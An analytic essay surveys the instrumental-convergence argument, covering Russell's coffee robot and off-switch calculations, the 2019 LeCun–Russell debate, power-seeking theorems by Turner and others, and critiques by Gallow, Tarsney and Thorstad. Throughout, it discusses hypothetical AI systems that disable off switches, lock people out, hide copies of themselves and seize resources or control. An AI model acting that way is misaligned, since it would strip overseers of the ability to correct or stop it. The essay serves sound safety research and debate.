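Bostrom claims that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, and attaches conditions to each.

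Survival matters only to an agent whose goal extends into the future. It may also matter less to software than to people, because a program might accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping the goal is more fundamental than keeping any particular machine running. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

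Much human acquisitiveness is about status, but Bostrom thinks a machine with nobody to impress could still have reason to keep gathering resources. Extra matter and energy could give it more computers, backups and defences, whatever it was trying to achieve. A spacecraft that could build copies of itself would let the machine gather distant resources with little effort, because it would need only one successful launch. So even a machine that cared about only a single planet might use the resources of other stars to protect it. But Bostrom also says that gathering more may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or faces equally powerful competitors.

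Some goals don't fit the pattern. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Researchers have since proved theorems about how common such exceptions are, though critics dispute how far the theorems apply to real machines.

Bostrom infers that a machine's long record of helpfulness could be poor evidence of what it would do with more power. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they supply its electricity. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed.

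### What the line about atoms asserts

The best-known summary of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk. He writes that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. In the surrounding passage, he imagines an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. The line therefore describes what an indifferent machine would do with enormous power, and is not an argument that a machine would get that power.

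Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on a blog. In the version Caplan (2016) quotes, leaving a person alive has an "opportunity cost" to a paperclip machine, the value of whatever else it could have done with the same material. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

Human bodies are a poor example if the line is taken literally. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so a machine that needed atoms would have little reason to start with them. The claim is much stronger when applied to what people need to stay alive. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, lists air, sunlight, water and food among the things a machine could put to other uses.

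Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's more mathematical version of this point. When a system chooses the values of *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about some of those. Suppose a machine divides 100 hectares between data centres and wheat, and its objective counts only computing. The best plan is 100 hectares of data centres and no wheat. The machine would choose this without any hostility to wheat, because wheat takes up land that data centres could use. It won't always push the other quantities to extremes, because it has no reason to change one that neither helps nor hinders its objective, such as the colour of the wheat growing on somebody else's land.

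### The coffee robot as a decision problem

A small calculation makes the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot precise. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and it values nothing else. There is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable its off switch first, which takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of 0.01.

If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. It disables the switch because it is then sure to deliver the coffee, for a score of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

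Its designers could add a penalty for doing so. Any penalty above 0.04 brings the value of disabling the switch below 0.95, and the robot then leaves it alone. But the penalty has to grow with the importance of the task:

| Value of the task | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.09 | none |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | more than 0.04 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.99 | more than 0.49 |
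| 1,000 | 950 | 999.99 | more than 49.99 |

In general, the robot disables the switch whenever *pV* > *k* + *c*, where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is the value of the task, *k* is the effort of disabling the switch and *c* is the penalty. Nothing in this formula stands for fear, ambition or dislike. The robot in the top row leaves its switch alone even without a penalty, because the task is worth too little to justify the effort.

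The formula also shows that the argument assumes a robot that knows about the switch, can disable it and gives no weight to anything the designers left out of the sum.

### The exchange of 2019

LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, posted the Scientific American article there, and Russell answered in the comments with a version of this problem. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every result and the rewards. A "human" might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will press the button however small the chance of a shutdown, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". That is correct if pressing the button doesn't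 reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it subtracts 0.01 and getting the coffee adds 1, the robot presses it only when the chance of a shutdown is above 1%.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. This is true of a task with a clear end, but Bostrom had already described how a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on counting them forever, because each check slightly raises the probability it assigns to having succeeded. A small penalty for each check would stop it. If the machine is 99.99% sure and success is worth 1, another check can gain it at most 0.0001, so it will stop once the penalty is larger than that. LeCun's reply is therefore a good argument for giving machines limited tasks and penalizing effort. It doesn't help with a goal that has no end, such as another commenter's example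 of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

LeCun's main defence was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. He thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without them, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that a coffee robot should understand that coffee isn't worth a human life. In the calculation above, the penalty is such a safeguard, and LeCun is right that it works. Designers could set it higher than the value of the task, so that it would work however likely a shutdown was.

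Deciding what to penalise is difficult. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, and the robot finds that it can lock the kitchen door for a penalty of 0.02 and keep everyone away from the switch. Locking the door is worth 0.98, which is still more than 0.95. The designers can penalise that too, but then they have to anticipate the robot's next trick. Richard Mallah objected in the thread that there are too many caveats to write down and that companies are under pressure to sell systems before getting them right.

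LeCun also expected people to correct a machine's objective after putting it to work. People already correct children's objectives through education and companies' through law, and he thought machines would be easier to correct because engineers can change their firmware. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

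Russell asked why Facebook had stopped. The company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. LeCun called the story unremarkable because Facebook had noticed bad effects and corrected them. The example supports Russell in showing that capable engineers give powerful systems bad objectives, and LeCun in showing that they can replace those objectives when the system cannot resist. A superintelligent machine might be able to resist. If the 0.05 in the calculation is the chance that engineers will replace the robot's objective before it delivers the coffee, the result is the same, and the robot has a reason to prevent the correction.

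LeCun proposed defensive machines in case the safeguards failed. He argued that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He had made the same suggestion in 2016, half in jest. If defensive machines raised the penalty for disabling the switch above 0.05, the robot would leave it alone. But the dangerous machine might have seized more computers before anyone noticed, and the defenders need well-designed objectives of their own. Russell called the idea terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, took the worry to be that the defenders would have weapons and could also be misaligned. LeCun answered that they would work like police, with authority over AI systems only.

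Anthony Zador, LeCun's co-author, questioned whether killing anyone would ever be the best plan. People might retaliate, and a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect its switch by other means, such as a force field. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who, when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, answers 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but few people would choose it. Zador thought people imagine killing first because humans so often resort to it, so he was again charging them with projecting human psychology, this time onto the robot's plan.

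The calculation partly supports Zador. If attacking a person carries more than a 5% chance that others will destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, the robot does better to risk being switched off. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had similarly argued that machines that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity would have less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador gave a good reason to expect fewer killings, but the force field would still leave people without control of the machine.

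LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, again citing orangutans. That may be true of animals, but in a machine that calculates, an instrumental goal is as strong as the difference it makes to achieving the built-in goal. Guarding the switch is therefore worth at most 0.05 to a robot whose coffee is worth 1, and at most 50 to a robot whose task is worth 1,000.

By the end, they agreed on a good deal. LeCun thought Russell would accept that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He suggested that they differed on the risk of accidentally building a system with an objective nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether people can handle misalignment, and guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied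 with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell would not. He was also afraid that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system even if safe designs existed.

Nobody in the thread argued that the coffee robot would need emotions to disable its off switch. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" of brilliant engineers who set moronic objectives. He and Russell disagreed about how reliably engineers can specify what they want.

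Russell's own answer, in the 2016 Scientific American article, was to replace fixed objectives with machines that try to satisfy human values but are uncertain what those are. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance that the coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 10% chance that it would do harm, worth −5, perhaps because the person is allergic. The person will switch the robot off only if the coffee is harmful. If the robot leaves the switch working, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 − 0.01 = 0.39. The robot therefore needs no penalty to make it leave the switch alone, because the person can tell whether the coffee is harmful and the robot can't. Its incentive to leave the switch alone shrinks as it becomes more certain of what people want, or if it learns that they often press the switch by mistake.

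### Goals that nobody chose

LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine a bad objective. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could acquire one without anyone choosing it. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into its code, and they can't tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate well and produced people who like sweet and fatty food, including junk food that harms them. On this account, developers have less control than someone who makes a foolish wish to a genie, because current methods can't reliably give a machine any chosen goal, foolish or wise. If that is right, modifying a machine's objective directly, as LeCun plans, is much harder than changing its firmware.

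LeCun offered a related defence in 2019, when he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, he said, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to any objective. MIRI expects this to change as companies build AI for long and difficult assignments, which a system can finish only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles. If a machine is pushing a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. Companies already sell agents that choose their own steps, which weakens LeCun's defence, though an agent that persists at one assignment doesn't necessarily have aims that outlast it.

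*Instrumental Convergence* begins with a superintelligence that has many strange preferences, perhaps millions, none of which would be best fulfilled by "today's humans being happy and alive and free". At least some of these preferences are open-ended, so more resources always help. Such a machine would have reason to survive, improve its technology and gather resources. Since it would prefer reliable plans, it would also have reason to hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it, for example by placing copies of itself on computers nobody knew about.

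Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize one motive that the coffee robot lacks, stopping people from building a rival superintelligence. They call this urgent because people decide when the rival arrives, and they think it could push a young AI into acting before it is ready.

An example with invented figures shows how the threat of a rival could lead a machine to attack early. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of taking control if it tries now, and a 99% chance if it waits ten years and people don't build a rival that ruins its plans. If the chance of such a rival is 5% each year, the machine has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through the ten years without one. Waiting then succeeds about 59% of the time, so the machine does better to wait. If the yearly chance is 10%, waiting succeeds only about 35% of the time, so it does better to act now. The threat of a rival doesn't guarantee an early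 attack, though, because a machine that could gain a lot by cooperating would have more reason to hold back, as Shulman argued.

A machine could stop people from building a rival without killing them, by controlling the supply of advanced computer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the machine would have no reason to stop there. MIRI adds that machines that copied themselves and built at great speed could give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI no longer saw people as a threat. How bad this would be for people depends on how fast these machines could multiply and build, and on whether the AI cared about people even slightly, which Yudkowsky and Soares think unlikely.

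MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon. The argument from indifference can't support such a high figure by itself. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that these instrumental goals serve "almost" any final goal. They accept that a superintelligence that cared deeply about humans is possible, but deny that current training methods are likely to produce one.

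## Would most goals lead a machine to seize resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, which can't establish how common a tendency is. For every machine that would gather computers to calculate pi, someone can imagine another whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals. They wanted to know whether the prediction that machines will seek power has a mathematical basis or, as LeCun, Zador and others suspected, comes from anthropomorphism.

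### A fork with four endings

Suppose a machine must choose between two roads. The left road leads to a single end state, A, where the machine stays for good. The right road leads to a junction, from which the machine can go on to B, C or D and stay there. The machine's goal assigns each state a reward, a number for how good it is to be there. Nobody knows the goal, so suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

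A machine that maximizes long-run reward goes to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are to the right, so the machine goes right three times in four. If the junction led to 999 end states instead of three, it would go right 99.9% of the time. It goes right only because most of the end states are there; its goal doesn't reward having options. A machine that considered only the reward of its next step would compare A with the junction itself and go right half the time.

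Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best reward a machine can get from there onward, averaged over the goals it might have:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the machine can collect starting in state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the machine no longer has any choice about it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the machine waits, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. At the fork, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three random rewards.

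Turner and colleagues use "most" goals to mean most of the rearrangements of any given goal, so their theorems don't depend on chance setting the rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest number lands on A in 6 of these and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that if the outcomes on one road include a copy of the outcomes on the other, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements favour the road with more outcomes as favour the one with fewer.

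Shutdown is an end state like A, because a machine cannot leave it. Machines that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a moment in Pac-Man when moving left means death. The player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by moving elsewhere, so left is the wrong move for most reward functions, most of which have nothing to do with the game's normal score. The same mathematics can also favour caution, since it suggests that most goals give a robot a reason not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it would reduce the robot's options.

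The theorems assume finitely many states and a machine that sees everything relevant about its situation and always chooses perfectly. They also require an exact match between the two sets of outcomes, which irregular randomness in the world can spoil. Even within the model, the road with more power isn't always the better one. In one example, one road leads to a place from which the machine can reach three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of those three. The first place gives the machine more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second road is the best choice for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals because going through the first place is a detour.

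None of the theorems is about seizing resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that machines that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power takes power from others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From perfect machines to trained ones

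The machines that developers train are imperfect, and they may not even be trying to get the reward used in training. In a footnote to an updated version of the paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that the reward function describes what a trained agent pursues, which is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning but is sometimes false.

A machine can show this tendency without choosing perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that many ways of making decisions produce it as long as they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the behaviour. Suppose an imperfect machine at the fork reaches its favourite end state only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If its favourite is on the right, it goes right 90% of the time. If its favourite is A, it goes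 right 30% of the time. Overall it goes right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, the same as the perfect machine, because it is equally error-prone whichever end state it favours.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained machine that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Suppose its goal favours shutdown there. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the machine can keep returning to gives a second goal. A machine with this second goal will avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to future rewards, because it can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly. The swap doesn't change any reward the machine received in training, so the training record fits both goals equally well. Developers who relied on that record alone could not tell which goal they had produced.

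But both results are based on counting possible goals, which doesn't tell us which goals training tends to produce. If developers could reliably produce machines that head for A, the number of endings to the right wouldn't matter.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a machine's desires might be as good as random, but still finds little reason to expect it to protect its life or gather resources. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's aims, but trying to become a billionaire would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail, so Gallow doesn't try.

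Gallow models random desires by giving every possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy the machine. The numbers have the same average for every history and are as likely to fall above it as below it. They are also independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. In any one-off choice between two actions, the machine is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, half of these random machines would rather seize a power station than leave it alone.

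When there are more than two options, or several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of an unpredictable action is an average over many possible histories, so it tends to be middling, and a middling action seldom beats all the others. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the machine is therefore somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
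- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose a machine will later choose between two prizes. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. If it changes them, it will end up with one particular prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two random numbers and changing them gives it a single one, so if all three numbers come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.
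- **Having more choices later.** If someone offers a machine a different prize each day until it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day, for the same reason that it goes right at the fork.

Gallow agrees with Bostrom about machines preserving their goals, at least in many simple decisions. But the bias toward more choices can lead a machine to risk its survival. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so all else being equal, a machine with randomly chosen goals will probably play. Becoming more intelligent would leave more to chance, because the machine can't foresee what it would choose afterward. And a world without people might offer a machine fewer choices, since other agents keep presenting it with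 new decisions.

Gallow also points out that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

The even odds are less reassuring than they sound, because they apply to pairs of complete plans, while whether a machine will gather resources depends on how its plan begins. At the fork, "go left to A" and "go right to B" each beat the other half the time, but three times in four the best plan overall begins by going right. Gallow recognises this effect and calls it the bias toward more choices. But Gallow's examples leave out the actions Bostrom had in mind, which make later actions more effective.

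Adding such an action can change the result greatly. Suppose a machine has ten hours to get as close as it can to one particular milestone on a 100-kilometre road with a milestone at every kilometre. It can crawl at 1 kilometre an hour, or spend the first hour building a cart and then travel at up to 5 kilometres an hour, which takes it as far as 45 kilometres. It can reach the first 10 milestones without the cart, but the cart gets it closer to the other 90. Building the cart is therefore better for 90% of these goals, although none of them involves a cart.

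The example assumes that the cart is sure to work, and Gallow could fairly answer that the results of new technology are often hard to predict. It also assumes that a near miss is better than a wide one. Under Gallow's independence assumption, knowing that a machine loves a world with 1,000 paperclips doesn't help us predict whether it would like one with 1,001. Hardly anyone would build a machine with such disorderly desires, and tools and resources are much more widely useful to a machine whose desires have some order. Gallow's paper convincingly shows that randomness alone doesn't predict catastrophe, but it is weaker as evidence that real machines will have no use for resources. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

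### When power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the idea of convergence without Turner's assumptions about rewards. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that are only probable. He assumes that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected value. Its goal is random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be preferred, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference between all outcomes.

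Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every option another position does, plus some extra ones. It is practically certain to choose a position that improves its prospects in every direction, and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. More money, energy or computing power might improve an agent's prospects in every direction, but Tarsney regards this link as more tenuous, because the assumption that such resources help with literally any goal is an idealisation.

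Most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may not even be possible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets a machine rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Each outcome is worth either 1 or 0 to the machine.

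| The machine's goal | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A machine that is easy to please prefers the veto, which guards against the one result it dislikes, while a machine that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents will choose without some knowledge of their goals.

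The difficulty largely disappears when a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. No other position could serve its goals much better, so it has reason to seek that power unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would set its goals back badly. The theorems predict much less in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't get close to absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous. Bostrom attached a similar condition. The argument's scope therefore depends partly on whether one AI system could become far more powerful than everyone else.

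One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But agents that want different things and won't defer have to take power from one another, at least in part. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that developers might make them averse to power or give them values that make their power harmless.

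### From useful to catastrophic

The argument that these theorems are meant to support ends with humanity losing control for good. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, holds that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. If their objectives are bad and people try to stop them, humans could end up permanently disempowered. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three separate claims within this kind of reasoning:

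1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Thorstad objects that claim 2 doesn't follow from claim 1, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad also argues that claim 3 doesn't follow from claim 2, because claim 2 leaves open how much power an agent wants. Like most people, Thorstad hopes for a monthly salary. Few people rob banks, and even fewer want to rule the world, partly because most people would find ruling it unappealing.

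The logical point is sound. However useful power is, someone still has to show that the machine has no goals or values that outweigh it. But the bank example can't show that a machine would hold back, because human values restrain Thorstad, and the dispute is about whether a machine would have anything similar.

Defenders of the argument reply that a misaligned machine would lack those values. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the machine gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that the desire outweighs this concern.

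Some AI agents have failed in milder ways. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much more. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

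This reply is weaker than the rest of the paper. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is poor evidence of what an agent would do in a real one, and researchers can test agents' behavior directly. Also, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, understanding what people want is not the same as caring about it.

Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorems are stronger. A machine that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone, and power in Turner's sense is as useful for saving whales as for conquest. The theorems would support claim 3 only if taking control from humanity were the best way to stay switched on or keep options open, and nobody has proved that.

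Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. At the fork with four endings, splitting A into nine states that differ only in which sheep the machine is counting makes it go left 9 times in 12. If such counts predicted what machines would do, engineers could keep them from seizing resources by telling them about Dreamland, which nobody believes. A defender could reasonably answer that a sensible machine would see all those states as much the same, but then nobody can count the outcomes until they know which differences matter to the machine.

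Thorstad's other objection is that the share of rearrangements favoring an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. That is the same three in four as at the fork, but it doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random.

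So the fraction of goals that favour power isn't the probability that a real machine will seek it. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad goes further and expects that a superintelligence with imperfect training would still reliably conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could reach that conclusion and not act on it. Whether it acts depends on how well training instils values, which neither the theorems nor Thorstad's objections can settle.

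The two sides also differ over how strong an argument has to be. Thorstad wants one strong enough to justify the attention governments now give to human extinction from AI. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Errands and ambitions

Mitchell's objection was that people sent for coffee don't gather the world's resources first. The best reply accepts that this is true of errands.

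A machine can completely, or almost completely, achieve a bounded goal with limited resources, whereas it can always make further progress on an open-ended one. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Suppose the milk is worth 10, each hour of delay subtracts 1, and going straight to the shop works 98% of the time. That plan is worth 9.8. If the machine first spends three hours acquiring money and spare robots to raise its chance of success to 99.9%, the plan is worth only about 7. Even without the deduction for delay, extra resources could add at most 0.2, the difference between 98% and certainty, so a small penalty for taking things would be enough to stop the machine.

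Suppose a machine wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in ten years. With its present computers it can calculate a trillion digits a year, or 10 trillion in all. If it spends the first year seizing a hundred times as many computers, it can calculate 900 trillion in the other nine. Even if it had only a 2% chance of success and would calculate nothing after a failure, it would do better on average to try, because 2% of 900 trillion is 18 trillion, which is more than 10 trillion. This is true if each extra digit is worth as much as the last and the machine cares about nothing else. A machine that valued each extra digit less than the last would be less willing to gamble, and one that cared about people might not gamble at all.

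People with larger aims, such as becoming president, do collect money and allies, though nobody does this to fetch coffee. Mitchell's example therefore shows that accumulation depends on the goal, not that intelligent agents refrain from it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) limits its prediction of power-seeking to systems with "broadly-scoped" misaligned goals. It also warns that such systems might behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour.

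Giving machines only bounded tasks is harder than it sounds. Curing cancer looks like a task with an end, but a machine told to cure it as quickly as possible could always look for a way to go faster. A machine may also be uncertain whether it has finished, like the one in Bostrom's example that keeps counting its paperclips. And training may produce an open-ended goal even when developers assign only bounded tasks. Mitchell's objection is a good reason to prefer bounded tasks. It would also be a good reason for confidence that machines would not seize resources if developers could ensure that the machines' goals were bounded too.

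Di Paolo's objection implies that survival can't be just a subgoal, because a machine that really cared about it would put it before any task. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them and overheats if it works too hard. Such a robot might ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow. Quanta Magazine's essay concludes that, on this view, Hinton's argument about subgoals fails.

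But Hinton's argument depends only on the machine's ability to plan, and Tarsney's account of power explains why. A machine that stays on can still choose to do nothing, and the world will then go much as it would have with the machine off. By staying on, the machine can therefore get nearly every result that shutdown would allow, and usually others too. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low because its designers programmed it to. A machine that understood batteries and had a floor to clean could work out the same plan without caring whether it existed.

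Di Paolo is right that this would be a different kind of self-preservation from an animal's. A machine that protects itself only for the sake of its task should accept shutdown once the task is complete, or if a replacement would do the work better, whereas a machine that cared about existing would resist even then. Engineers could use this difference by giving machines tasks that end, but it matters less to someone who tries to switch the machine off halfway through a task. Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems want anything, similarly acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role.

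## What does human treatment of animals show?

Human treatment of animals is a real example of how far more capable agents behave toward weaker ones, which theorems about randomly chosen goals can't show. People have used it to warn about machines for more than 150 years. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, quotes Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which opponents of machinery fear that people will rank no higher compared with their machines than "the beasts of the field" do compared with people. Alan Turing mentioned the novel in 1951, when he told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control at some stage.

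### Gorillas, ants, chickens and horses

Writers on AI have since compared humans with several other animals, and the point changes with the animal.

Russell's gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can stay in control alongside more intelligent machines. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split roughly ten million years ago, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The question doesn't assume that a machine would dislike people or want their land. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued more briefly that intelligence gives humans power over other species. Since people are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, he concluded, they will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

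Russell sometimes uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas. In a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he said that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but that humans are destroying them anyway. He concluded that a machine needn't beat humans at everything to be dangerous. The memory claim is doubtful. In the best-known experiments, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered where numerals had flashed up on a screen, but people who practised the task later did about as well. Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, since many animals beat humans at something. He explained the gorilla problem again in December 2025, on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), and returned to the chimpanzee comparison two months later in a Handelsblatt interview, *Es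 ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026).

The physicist Stephen Hawking made a different point with ants when he answered questions on Reddit. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the water will cover it. The ants die as a side effect of a project that has nothing to do with them. Hawking said the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". The physicist Max Tegmark reproduces the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) and tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Hawking used the passage again in his last book, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows.

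In a June 2025 interview, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said that nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of humans. He added that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken", an animal that people breed for food. His host said that his French bulldog has no idea where he goes in the morning, and Hinton agreed that the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be like that.

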